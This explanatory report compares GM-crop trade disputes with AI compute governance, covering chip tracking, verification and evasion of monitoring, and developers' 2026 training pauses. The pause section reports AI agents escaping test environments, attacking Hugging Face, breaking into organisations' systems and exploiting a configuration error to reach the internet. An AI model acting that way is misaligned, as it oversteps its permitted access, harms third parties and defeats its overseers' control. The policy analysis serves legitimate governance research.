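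Economic interests explain why so few Europeans defended genetically modified crops. Seed companies designed their first products for American farmers, who grow maize and soybeans on a very large scale. European shoppers saw little benefit from a crop that saved farmers money on insecticide, and supermarkets competed to remove genetically modified ingredients from their own brands. Thomas Bernauer argued in *Genes, Trade, and Regulation* (2003) that these pressures tightened European rules, because governments that wanted stricter rules could act on their own and the EU then had to accommodate them.

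Planting patterns support this explanation. MON810 is still the only genetically modified crop that European farmers grow commercially. Farmers in the EU grew just under 50,000 hectares of it in 2023, down from almost 150,000 in 2013. Nearly all of it was in Spain, where the corn borer is a serious pest in the Ebro valley, and most of the rest was in Portugal. The consultancy AgbioInvestor estimates that the United States had about 75 million hectares of genetically modified crops in 2024, some 1,500 times the EU's 2023 area. Roughly 85 per cent of American maize now has Bt genes, mostly in newer varieties that combine several.

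Legal tradition is harder to assess. Since 1993 the EU's treaties have included the precautionary principle, which holds that governments may take protective measures before a harm is scientifically established. Sheila Jasanoff argued in *Designs on Nature* (2005) that Americans and Europeans also have different ideas of what a regulator must justify to the public. But David Vogel showed in *The Politics of Precaution* (2012) that the United States often had the stricter health and environmental rules until about 1990, and a fixed national culture cannot explain a reversal within a few years.

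Institutions probably mattered more than culture. In the United States, a company that satisfied the agencies could sell seed throughout the country. In the EU, it also needed the support of many governments, each answerable to its own voters, and a handful of them could delay approval for all. The 1990 directive gave them a vote whenever a company used genetic engineering. BSE and public distrust then gave ministers a reason to withhold their votes, and few farmers outside Spain complained.

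## What happens when national crop rules meet in trade

American maize growers had more reason to complain. In the three years before the standstill, they sold the EU about $300 million of maize a year. During the standstill, sales fell to less than a tenth of that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Agricultural Biotechnology* (2010). The EU had approved MON810 and a few other types of maize, but American farmers also grew types it had not approved. Grain from many farms goes into the same silos and ships, and keeping the approved types separate cost too much for exporters to go on selling to the EU at the same level.

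### Three sets of international rules

Every member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) accepts its Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures, or SPS Agreement, which took effect in 1995. It covers rules that protect people, animals and plants from unsafe food, pests and disease. A government may choose its level of protection, but it must base each rule on a risk assessment and may not keep the rule without sufficient scientific evidence. It must also complete its approval procedures "without undue delay".

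Article 5.7 makes an exception under four conditions, which Oliva and Zarrilli (2007) list in *WTO Panel Report on the "EC–Biotech" Case*, a paper for the UN's trade and development body. There must be too little evidence to assess the risk, and the government must act on the information available, look for more, and review its measure within a reasonable time. A precautionary ban can therefore be legal, but only temporarily.

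The Codex Alimentarius Commission, a food standards body run by two UN agencies, adopted guidelines in 2003 for assessing food from genetically modified plants. Assessors compare the plant with a conventional counterpart and examine the differences. For example, they check whether a new protein is toxic or might cause allergies, and whether the modification has changed the plant's nutrients. Codex standards are voluntary, but WTO panels presume that food rules conforming to them are legal. A government that wants a stricter rule has to justify it with a risk assessment. The guidelines don't cover environmental effects, and they leave each government to decide how much risk to accept.

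The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, adopted in January 2000 and in force since September 2003, gives importing countries more freedom than the SPS Agreement does. It applies to living modified organisms, so it covers seed and whole maize kernels but not flour or oil. An exporter of seed for planting needs the importing government's consent before the first shipment. For grain that people or animals will eat, governments announce their approvals in a shared database, and each importing country applies its own rules. In both cases, an importing country may refuse a crop when scientists are uncertain how much harm it could do. It does not then have to look for more evidence, which the SPS Agreement would require.

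Several major exporters did not join the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety. According to the WTO's *European Communities* (2006), the United States did not sign the Protocol, while Canada and Argentina signed but did not ratify it. Australia did not join either. By Oliva and Zarrilli's figures, the United States, Canada and Argentina had about 77 per cent of the world's area of genetically modified crops in 2006. Brazil, the other large grower, joined. The negotiators never settled whether the Protocol or earlier treaties should prevail in a conflict. The Protocol's preamble states that it does not change countries' rights under earlier treaties, but also that it is not subordinate to them.

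### Stray grains

In 1998 the EPA registered StarLink, a Bt maize later sold by Aventis CropScience, for animal feed but not for food. Its insecticidal protein, like many allergens, broke down slowly in tests that imitate digestion, so the agency could not rule out allergic reactions. Farmers planted it on less than half a per cent of American maize land. In September 2000 a coalition of campaign groups found StarLink DNA in taco shells. Food companies recalled about 300 products, and Japan and South Korea cut their purchases of American maize.

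Colin Carter and Aaron Smith calculated in *Estimating the Market Effect of a Food Scare* (2007) that StarLink lowered American maize prices by about 7 per cent for at least a year. Government scientists tested blood from 17 people who thought they had reacted to the maize and found no sign of an allergy to the protein. The EPA's advisers thought the test was not good enough to settle the question.

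Six years later, traces of LL601 turned up in American long-grain rice. Companies had field-tested this herbicide-tolerant rice until 2001 but had never sold it. After the USDA announced the discovery in August 2006, the EU demanded tests on American rice and Japan stopped importing the long-grain kind. The USDA cleared LL601 for planting that November, but its investigators never found out how it had reached the food supply. In 2011 Bayer CropScience, which owned LL601, agreed to pay farmers up to $750 million.

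Differences between national rules made the StarLink and LL601 accidents more expensive but did not cause them, because both accidents also broke American rules. After the USDA cleared LL601, American mills could sell rice containing it in the United States but still could not ship it to Europe.

Trade was also disrupted when countries approved the same crop at different times. Syngenta began selling Viptera, an insect-resistant maize, to American farmers in 2011, before China had approved it. In November 2013 Chinese officials began turning away American cargoes that contained Viptera, which China did not approve until December 2014. Farmers sued Syngenta for lost sales, and the company settled for about $1.5 billion. Syngenta had broken no American safety rule, and it blamed the fall in maize prices on a record harvest.

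The EU's rules on traces of modified crops had a similar effect. A 50,000-tonne cargo could contain up to 450 tonnes of approved modified maize without a label if the mixing was accidental, but any detectable amount of an unapproved type made the cargo illegal. From 2007 this restriction blocked American exports of corn gluten, a by-product that farmers use as feed. In 2011 the EU began to tolerate up to 0.1 per cent of unapproved material in feed, mainly from crops already waiting for its approval.

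Seed companies and governments learned to hold back genetically modified crops until foreign buyers would accept them. Monsanto shelved a herbicide-tolerant wheat in 2004 after foreign buyers threatened to buy their wheat elsewhere. Argentina approved a drought-tolerant wheat in 2020 but did not allow sales until Brazil, its main customer, agreed to import it. The importer that takes longest to decide can therefore determine when farmers in another country may plant a crop.

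### Pressure on African and Asian governments

Some governments restricted modified crops because they feared losing European customers. Namibia stopped buying modified maize from South Africa as cattle feed to protect its beef exports, although European law did not require labels on meat from animals fed on it. After the LL601 affair, rice exporters in Thailand and Vietnam promised to sell only unmodified rice, and Indian exporters asked their government to keep field trials away from regions that grow basmati. Guillaume Gruère and Debdatta Sengupta concluded in *GM-free private standards and their effects on biosafety decision-making in developing countries* (2009) that importing companies influenced such decisions, and that officials sometimes overestimated the exports at risk.

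Zambia is the most disputed case. In 2002, when drought had left nearly three million Zambians in need of food aid, President Levy Mwanawasa refused American maize because some of it was genetically modified. The World Food Programme and the World Health Organization said the maize was unlikely to harm anyone. Zambian scientists replied that Zambians ate maize at most meals and Americans ate much less of it, so its safety record in America was little evidence that it was safe for Zambians. The government also feared that farmers would plant the kernels and that Zambia would then lose exports to Europe.

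Robert Paarlberg, in *Starved for Science* (2008), blamed European governments and campaigners for spreading fears about genetically modified crops, and said these fears hurt hungry Africans more than they hurt Europeans. Noah Zerbe argued in *Feeding the Famine?* (2004) that the United States was using food aid to open African markets to its biotechnology companies.

Paarlberg's argument explains the fear about exports, but Zambia also refused milled maize, which nobody could plant. Doubts about safety, or distrust of the people offering reassurance, must have mattered too. Zerbe is right that donors had alternatives, such as giving money to buy unmodified grain in the region, and the World Food Programme found some replacement food. But when Mwanawasa turned the maize away, he could not be sure that enough would arrive.

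Critics of strict regulation often cite Golden Rice as well. Scientists announced it in 2000 as a remedy for vitamin A deficiency, which can blind and kill children. The grain contains beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. The Philippines did not approve it for planting until 2021, and in April 2024 the country's Court of Appeals revoked the permit, citing unresolved safety questions.

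Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman, in *The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition* (2014), estimated that a decade of delay in introducing Golden Rice had led to the loss of at least 1.4 million years of healthy life in India. Glenn Stone and Dominic Glover replied in *Disembedding Grain* (2017) that the rice had not been ready, partly because early versions yielded less than the varieties farmers already grew. Because of these breeding problems, an estimate that assumes a finished product overstates the harm regulation did in those years. But the problems do not explain the 2024 ruling, which stopped a rice that Filipino farmers had already harvested.

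The developers of Golden Rice asked regulators in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States to approve it as food, although they did not intend to sell it there. Without those approvals, a few stray grains of Golden Rice could have held up exports of ordinary rice from Asia.

### The case against Europe

On 13 May 2003 the United States and Canada began a WTO case against the EU over its standstill, and Argentina followed a day later. Egypt had agreed to join them but soon withdrew, and American officials then put off trade talks with Egypt. Oliva and Zarrilli report that in its first submission the United States blamed the standstill for encouraging developing countries to restrict modified crops and research on them. The EU replied that it was defending every country's right to assess such products carefully before allowing their sale.

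According to *Biotech Products WTO Panel Report* (Wüger, 2006), the complaint covered the general standstill, delays to 27 specific products, and nine bans that Austria, France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg had placed on crops the EU had already approved. WTO panels are supposed to finish in about six months, but this one took more than two years. The WTO published the panel's 1,087-page report on 29 September 2006 (WTO, 2006).

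The EU denied that it had imposed a moratorium. The panel found that it had done so in practice from June 1999 to August 2003, and that this had caused undue delay, which the panel defined as an "unjustifiable loss of time". The panel considered whether the delay was justified because the EU was waiting for its new laws on labelling and tracing, but noted that the EU could have attached such conditions to individual approvals. It also considered whether the delay was justified because the science was still developing. It accepted that a government may take the time it reasonably needs to check a product, but found that a government may not put off a decision indefinitely because knowledge is incomplete.

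The panel found undue delay for 24 of the 27 products. It gave more weight to the reason for a delay than to its length. Approval of one modified potato had been pending for more than seven years, but the complainants had not shown that the time was wasted.

The national bans failed because EU scientists had already assessed the crops and found them acceptable. The panel concluded that the evidence was sufficient for a risk assessment, so the six governments could not rely on the exception in Article 5.7. A government may follow a minority of scientists, but the panel expected that minority's view to appear in a risk assessment, and none of the six had produced one that met the standard.

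Oliva and Zarrilli worried that, under this reasoning, an assessment by one country showing that the evidence was sufficient might prevent every other country from calling it insufficient. The WTO's Appellate Body was more flexible in a 2008 dispute over hormone-treated beef, accepting that new research can cast enough doubt on an existing assessment to justify a temporary measure.

### What the panel did not decide

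The panel did not rule on whether genetically modified food is safe. It also did not decide whether the EU may require special approval for modified crops, because the complainants had not challenged that law. *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report*, a commentary for the American Society of International Law, explains that the panel avoided judging the science behind the standstill by treating the standstill as a way of running the approval procedure, not as a health measure that needed its own risk assessment.

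The EU had asked the panel to interpret the SPS Agreement in light of the precautionary principle and the Cartagena Protocol. The panel called the principle's legal status "unsettled" and did not rule on it. It held that it did not have to consider the Protocol because some WTO members, including all three complainants, were not parties to it. By this reasoning, a panel might not have to consider a treaty if even one WTO member had not joined it. Several African governments had based strict import rules on the Protocol and could no longer assume that it would help them in a trade dispute.

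The EU did not appeal. It had already resumed approvals, so the finding on the standstill changed little. Telos' *GMO's, WTO and the EU* (2006) pointed out that even for the delayed products, the EU only had to reach a decision, not approve them.

The national bans proved harder to remove. The WTO adopted the report on 21 November 2006. Four weeks later, only four of the EU's 25 governments supported a proposal to make Austria lift its bans on two types of maize. In 2008 Austria allowed imports of both for food and feed but kept its ban on planting them.

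The United States reserved the right to retaliate and, in early 2008, asked for permission to impose trade sanctions. The request went to arbitration, according to the WTO (2008), but American officials chose to keep negotiating. Canada settled in 2009 and Argentina in 2010, each in return for twice-yearly meetings with the EU about trade in modified crops. The US Trade Representative's undated web page, *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, lists the American case as "Pending".

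### Mexico's tortillas

In February 2023 Mexico banned genetically modified maize in dough and tortillas and told government agencies to phase it out of other food and animal feed. Mexico, the largest foreign buyer of American maize, bought $5.6 billion worth in 2024, according to USTR's *United States Welcomes Mexico’s Actions Towards Resolving USMCA Biotech Corn Dispute* (2025). The United States complained under the USMCA, its trade agreement with Mexico and Canada, which has rules on food and plant health much like the WTO's.

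Mexico argued that its people eat unusually large amounts of maize, so foreign safety studies might not apply to them, and that imported kernels could cross with its native varieties. On 20 December 2024 the panel upheld all seven American claims. Beveridge & Diamond's *Mexico Bans the Cultivation of Genetically Modified Corn* notes that the panel did so partly because Mexico had not based its measures on relevant international standards. The panel accepted that Mexico's concerns were sincere and suggested that Mexico investigate them through a proper risk assessment.

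The Mexican government complained that the panel had failed to consider its scientific evidence, according to Wise (2025) in *Mexico's act of resistance over GM corn*. It still complied, and withdrew the measures on 5 February 2025. Opportimes reports that the economy ministry called the dispute system a key part of the agreement and noted that Mexico had won an earlier case over cars.

President Claudia Sheinbaum had by then asked Congress to add a ban on planting genetically modified maize to the constitution. Analysts told Reuters that this could cause more tension with the United States (*After trade dispute, Mexico officially bans the planting of GM corn*, 2025). She signed the ban on 17 March. American farmers can still sell their grain to Mexico, and seed companies lost little, because court orders had kept them out of the Mexican market since 2013. But the ban does not fully protect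 native maize, because an imported kernel can still grow if a farmer plants it.

Austria and Mexico thus ended up with similar policies, allowing imports but banning cultivation. The EU gave all its members this option in 2015. Trade panels can fault a government's procedure if it has stalled an application, failed to assess a risk or ignored its own scientists, and the winning country can then seek permission to retaliate. But panels cannot create agreement on how much risk is acceptable, which the SPS Agreement leaves each government to decide. Mexico changed its import rules within seven weeks of losing, and wrote its objection to the crop into its constitution six weeks after that.

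## What could be counted and inspected in AI

Customs officials can test a shipment of maize for inserted DNA, and nuclear inspectors can weigh plutonium. Officials enforcing a rule on AI would also need something to count or inspect. Vermeer compares AI with nuclear technology and genetic engineering partly by asking whether governments could control something physical. He also asks how hard it was to enter the field and whether people agreed about the danger. The table adds genetically modified crops, which he does not discuss.

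| | Nuclear technology | Recombinant DNA in the 1970s | Genetically modified crops | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Enriched uranium and plutonium | At first, plasmids from a few laboratories; soon almost nothing | Seed from a few companies | Advanced chips |
| Ease of detection | Large plants easy, small enrichment plants hard | Hard from outside the laboratory | Easy with a DNA test, except for some edited plants | Large data centres easy, small ones hard, copied weights nearly impossible |
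| Ease of copying | Low, because every bomb needs new material | High, because bacteria multiply | High for seed that farmers can save | Very high, because the weights are a file |
| Actors | Mainly governments | Academic biologists, then companies | A few seed companies, millions of farmers | A few companies at the frontier, very many users |
| Civilian value | Electricity, medicine | Research, medicines | Pest and weed control | Broad commercial use |
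| Agreement on the danger | Wide | Wide on the need for caution, less on the size of the risk | Little between the United States and Europe | Disputed |

Some of Vermeer's 2024 judgments are now dated. He wrote that AI, like nuclear technology, demands an extremely high level of equipment and expertise. That is still true of training a frontier model, but much less so of using a capable one. Many developers now release open-weight models, which anyone can download. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) points out that programs such as Ollama can run compressed versions on consumer hardware, where no cloud company can monitor them. Vermeer also wrote that recombinant DNA was not dual-use at the time of Asilomar, but American policy on dangerous pathogen research now assumes that it is.

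His doubts about consensus have held up better. He thought speculative accounts of an AI catastrophe could not support strong rules the way detailed scenarios of nuclear war had. The warnings now come from more powerful people, but at the UN Security Council in September 2026, governments still disagreed about how to respond to them.

### Is compute the uranium of AI?

Compute is comparable to uranium in terms of supply, and advanced chips may even be easier to control. Many countries have uranium deposits, but only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures almost all of those chips, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the fast memory they use.

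*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study for the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, concludes that inspectors could track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. If tracking failed, governments could halt production. The study covers only technical feasibility, not whether Taiwan, the Netherlands or the chip companies would agree.

Ownership of the chips is also fairly concentrated. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. But it also estimates that the five AI developers with the most compute together used less than half of the world's supply, so inspecting only the leading developers would not be enough.

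Chips that companies have already sold are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips, of which researchers could trace 15.7 million to specific owners. They think more work would identify the owners of most of the rest, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for.

Smuggling accounts for some of the uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China by the end of 2025 in violation of American export controls. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total AI compute. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a check similar to those used in nuclear accounting, which compares what one country shipped with what another received. China recorded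 $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with smuggling but does not prove it.

The comparison with uranium works less well once the chips are running. A government that wants to make a bomb has to take plutonium from a stock, and inspectors can look for the shortfall. Training a forbidden model produces a file and uses up no chips, so an inspector who counts them will find none missing. Inspectors can also measure uranium to tell whether it is reactor fuel or has been enriched to 60 per cent, but a chip that has trained a dangerous model looks the same as one that has been answering customers' questions.

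In this respect chips are more like centrifuges than like uranium. Their importance depends on how many there are, how long they run and what the operator does with them.

### What inspectors could see from outside

A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and turns nearly all of it into heat. The building might cover only 2,000 square metres, but it would need cooling towers or large chillers that few buildings of that size have. In the United States, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones. They also cite a test of software that looks for data centres in satellite images. The software recognised every site above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all the smaller ones.

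The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket. A hundred chips fit into a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. Electricity records have a similar limit. An electricity company would notice a customer that used 10 megawatts day and night, but the customer could be a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine. A site with a hundred chips would use about as much electricity as a medium-sized business, of which there are millions.

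Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could find most data centres with at least about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tried to hide them. They acknowledge that this figure comes from a single analysis of public information, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But they cannot rule out that a determined government could hide between 10,000 and 100,000 chips at a site. If inspectors tracked all new chips, they would need to search only once, to establish the starting stock, much as they did in South Africa.

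Copied weights leave no such traces. A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Gomes reports that the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025. He also describes how Xiangyu Qi and colleagues (2024) undid a model's safety training with ten examples for less than 20 cents. A change that small would fall below any limit on compute.

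Ideas are even harder to contain, because an engineer can take a better training method to a new employer without copying anything. Vermeer sees a warning in the history of encryption, which scrambles data so that only the intended reader can understand it. For about two decades the United States restricted exports of strong encryption products, but determined foreign users got them anyway and American companies lost sales. Free-speech law also gave the government a weak basis for controlling published software. Vermeer advises governments to be wary of any AI rule that depends heavily on controlling software or weights.

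### Checking what the chips are doing

Satellites can find a data centre but cannot tell whether its chips are training a new model or running an old one. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, adapt the IAEA's approach to this problem in a working paper for RAND, which had not yet gone through formal peer review. Companies and governments would declare their large clusters and what they used them for. Inspectors would then have to establish four things:

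- the declared work really took place;
- it complied with the rules;
- the declared clusters did no other large-scale work;
- there were no undeclared clusters.

Methods that rely on people are the closest to ready. Governments could interview staff, use their intelligence services, and protect and reward employees who report violations. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to set up, but say their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A run on 100,000 chips involves many people, but a government could choose a much smaller team for a secret run on 1,000.

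Technical methods could provide stronger evidence but need much more research. Security features in the chips could reliably record the work each chip does. Separate devices could monitor the data that chips exchange or measure the chips' power use. Inspectors could then repeat part of the declared work on computers that both sides trust and check whether the results match. Baker and colleagues found plausible solutions to every problem they identified, but they expect governments could get around the technical methods until engineers build and test better equipment.

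Secrecy is a large part of the difficulty. A company's weights are among its most valuable assets, and no government will hand them to a rival's inspectors. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a proposed system of checks for the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared the loss of proprietary information. Some AI chips already offer confidential computing, which is meant to let an outsider run an agreed test on a model without seeing the weights. The UK government's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic. Baker and colleagues think determined attackers could probably defeat current versions of the technology.

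Inspectors could measure a data centre's power use to estimate how much work it could have done, then subtract the work its owner declared. Like the material balance at a plutonium plant, the result would have a margin of error. If inspectors could account for the work of a 145,000-chip data centre only to within 4 per cent, the unexplained part could be the work of 5,800 chips.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues, includes checks of this kind. It would also let inspectors limit how fast chips exchange data, to help them tell forbidden training from the permitted use of existing models. The treaty's technical body would develop better monitoring tools. If those tools were not good enough, inspectors could require the owner to switch the chips off, which is easy to verify but expensive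 for the owner.

### A threshold that shrinks

Most proposals apply only above a certain amount of compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities", which gives its developer extra duties. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four draft agreements that would ban training above a limit. The strictest sets the limit at 10^24 operations, and the two loosest set it at 10^27, a thousand times higher.

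The largest training run known to Epoch AI in September 2026 used about 5×10^26 operations to train Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Larger runs may exist, because many developers do not disclose how much compute they use. Epoch AI has had to estimate some models' training compute from their test scores.

In training, an H100 can sustain about 4×10^14 operations a second, and 100 days contain 8.64 million seconds. The number of chips needed for a run the size of Grok 4's in that time is:

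5×10^26 ÷ (4×10^14 × 8,640,000) ≈ 145,000

This is about a fifth of the computing power of the largest known AI data centre, the Amazon and Anthropic site in New Carlisle, Indiana. A site of that size would be hard to hide.

But researchers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less compute. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that the amount needed falls by a factor of two to six each year. If the amount fell threefold each year, it would be 27 times smaller after three years. The table shows the effect on the example, assuming one kilowatt per chip.

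| Yearly fall in compute needed | Chips needed after three years | Power | Visibility from outside, if nobody hides the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 145,000 | 145 megawatts | Easy to find |
| Twofold | 18,000 | 18 megawatts | Probably possible to find |
| Threefold | 5,400 | 5.4 megawatts | Hard to distinguish from other buildings |
| Sixfold | 670 | 0.7 megawatts | Very hard to distinguish |

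At the threefold rate, 10,000 chips would be enough after about two and a half years, and at the sixfold rate, after 18 months. The 5,400 chips in the table are also fewer than the 5,800 that a 4 per cent accounting error could hide inside a declared data centre.

These rates are very uncertain. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives estimates from three to 60 times a year. At 60 times a year, the calculation produces less than one chip after three years, so that rate could hardly apply to every capability for so long. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models trained with similar amounts of compute and found that some groups had improved 16 times as fast as others.

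Developers can also use fewer chips if the chips are newer and do more work, or if they train for longer. For example, a developer could use 1,800 chips for 300 days instead of 5,400 for 100. Some of the draft agreements therefore limit a cluster's speed as well as the total number of operations. Better methods of training over slow connections may also let developers spread the work across several small sites.

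Physics prevents the amount of plutonium a bomb needs from falling threefold every year like this, though critics may dispute the IAEA's threshold of 8 kg. But the equipment for making bomb material has become easier to hide. Centrifuges use about a fiftieth of the electricity that the old diffusion plants needed for the same enrichment. That change took decades, which gave inspectors much more time to adapt.

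### Can the rules keep up?

One reply is that regulators can lower the compute threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which calls for governments to be able to pause AI development, suggests that an expert panel review the threshold regularly. The panel could lower it whenever a new model matched an older one's test results with less compute. The European Commission can already update the AI Act's threshold without a new law.

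This would keep the legal limit up to date, but it would also bring more data centres under inspection over time. Even an unchanged limit would cover a growing number of models. Epoch AI projected that about 30 models would exceed 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would monitor clusters of as few as 16 H100s. Honest owners could register clusters that small, but inspectors would have little chance of finding unregistered ones from outside. According to *The Closing Window*, compute rules would probably become unworkable if one consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

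Supporters of compute limits also point out that the most advanced work still needs the largest clusters. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. While this continues, new capabilities should usually appear first in a few very large data centres. Smaller developers may also gain less from better methods than the average rates suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to a new model design (the transformer) and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The benefits of both depend on scale. If later improvements also work best at large scale, 5,400 chips may not be enough in three years.

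However, training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Epoch AI concluded that the final training run for OpenAI's GPT-5 used less compute than the one for GPT-4.5, although GPT-5's total including experiments was probably higher. A rule that counts only the final run would miss those experiments. The news site Transformer reported in *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that testers did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

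Baker and colleagues accept that no fixed limit can hold indefinitely, but they think inspection could give governments time to study the newest capabilities and prepare defences before everyone has them. How much time depends partly on how quickly open-weight models catch up, because anyone who can download a capable model does not need to train one. In *How Far Behind Are Open Models?* (2024), Ben Cottier and colleagues found that the best open models had matched the best closed ones on various tests after 5 to 22 months. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the average lag was only about three months. Test scores may understate the gap, since developers can tune a model to do well on familiar tests. But if the lag is anywhere near three months, the three-year example is far too optimistic about how long a capability stays with its inventor.

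Running models on a large scale takes compute too. A thief with a stolen frontier model might run a few copies on modest equipment, but would need a large data centre to run millions. Inspectors could therefore still detect some of the most ambitious misuse after the weights had leaked. This protection is also weakening. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. And some misuse may not need many copies. Someone who wanted help with a single weapon might need only a few useful answers from one copy, whereas a nationwide disinformation campaign might require thousands of chips.

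## Developers' promises and national AI laws beside the biological precedents

Inspections like these are still proposals. In 2026 AI companies decided for themselves when to stop training, as the biologists had decided for themselves when to stop experiments in 1974. Individual governments set the binding rules, as they had for genetically modified crops.

### From principles to a pause letter

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute invited AI researchers to Asilomar, where the biologists had met in 1975. The researchers agreed on 23 principles, each supported by at least 90 per cent of those present. These included principles that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety and that AI systems that improve themselves should be strictly controlled. The signatories included Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. The principles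 did not call for a halt to any work, and a developer could sign all 23 without changing any planned experiments. Biologists in 1975, by contrast, could look up the containment required for particular work, such as experiments with frog genes.

The institute's letter of March 2023 was more specific. It called for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, and said outsiders should be able to verify the halt. If laboratories refused, it said, governments should impose a moratorium. More than 30,000 people signed, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not, and no leading developer announced a halt. Elon Musk signed in the same month he registered his own AI company. In May Altman told the Senate that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months. That came close to what the letter called for, but OpenAI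 had set the schedule itself and nobody outside the company could check it.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. A new version removed this commitment on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer hold back if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that if it alone stopped, the most advanced work would be left to less careful developers.

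### The training halts of 2026

Within months, both companies stopped some of their training anyway. In July OpenAI's agents left a test environment and attacked the website Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests.

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had halted reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards success. The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* reports that the company also held back its largest planned run. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*, Altman thought the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but said OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime." Anthropic disclosed a partial pause at the end of the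 month. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, note that the company had earlier said it would not need to pause if its safeguards were followed.

In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and the company again stopped training its most capable models. It then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and repaired the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October, according to the Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

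Anthropic's longest halt concerns pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company has also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety work.

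| Halt | What stopped | How long | Who could check | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists, 1974–75 | Two types of gene-cloning experiment | Seven months | No inspectors, though colleagues might notice | Agreement on graded rules at Asilomar |
| Pause letter, 2023 | Nothing at the leading developers | Six months proposed | Nobody | Never began |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release; its largest planned run | Two weeks; until 28 August for the largest run | OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests and tighter monitoring |
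| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Some higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks | Anthropic | Anthropic's own decision |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | At most 11 days | OpenAI | Repairs to its defences |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Anthropic, and perhaps evaluators with inside access | Still in force in early December |

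### Who can confirm a pause

A company might present an ordinary gap between training runs as a sacrifice for safety. 刘 (2026), in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reports that some people online suspected OpenAI of this in August, since from outside a safety pause looks much like a training run that has gone badly. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and needed its computers for the next stage anyway.

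Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date. It also supplies the best evidence that the delay is real, which is that Anthropic disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public. A false statement in a prospectus could bring legal penalties, unlike one in a chief executive's essay. Even so, investors learned only that the company had moved a date, and Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough to start.

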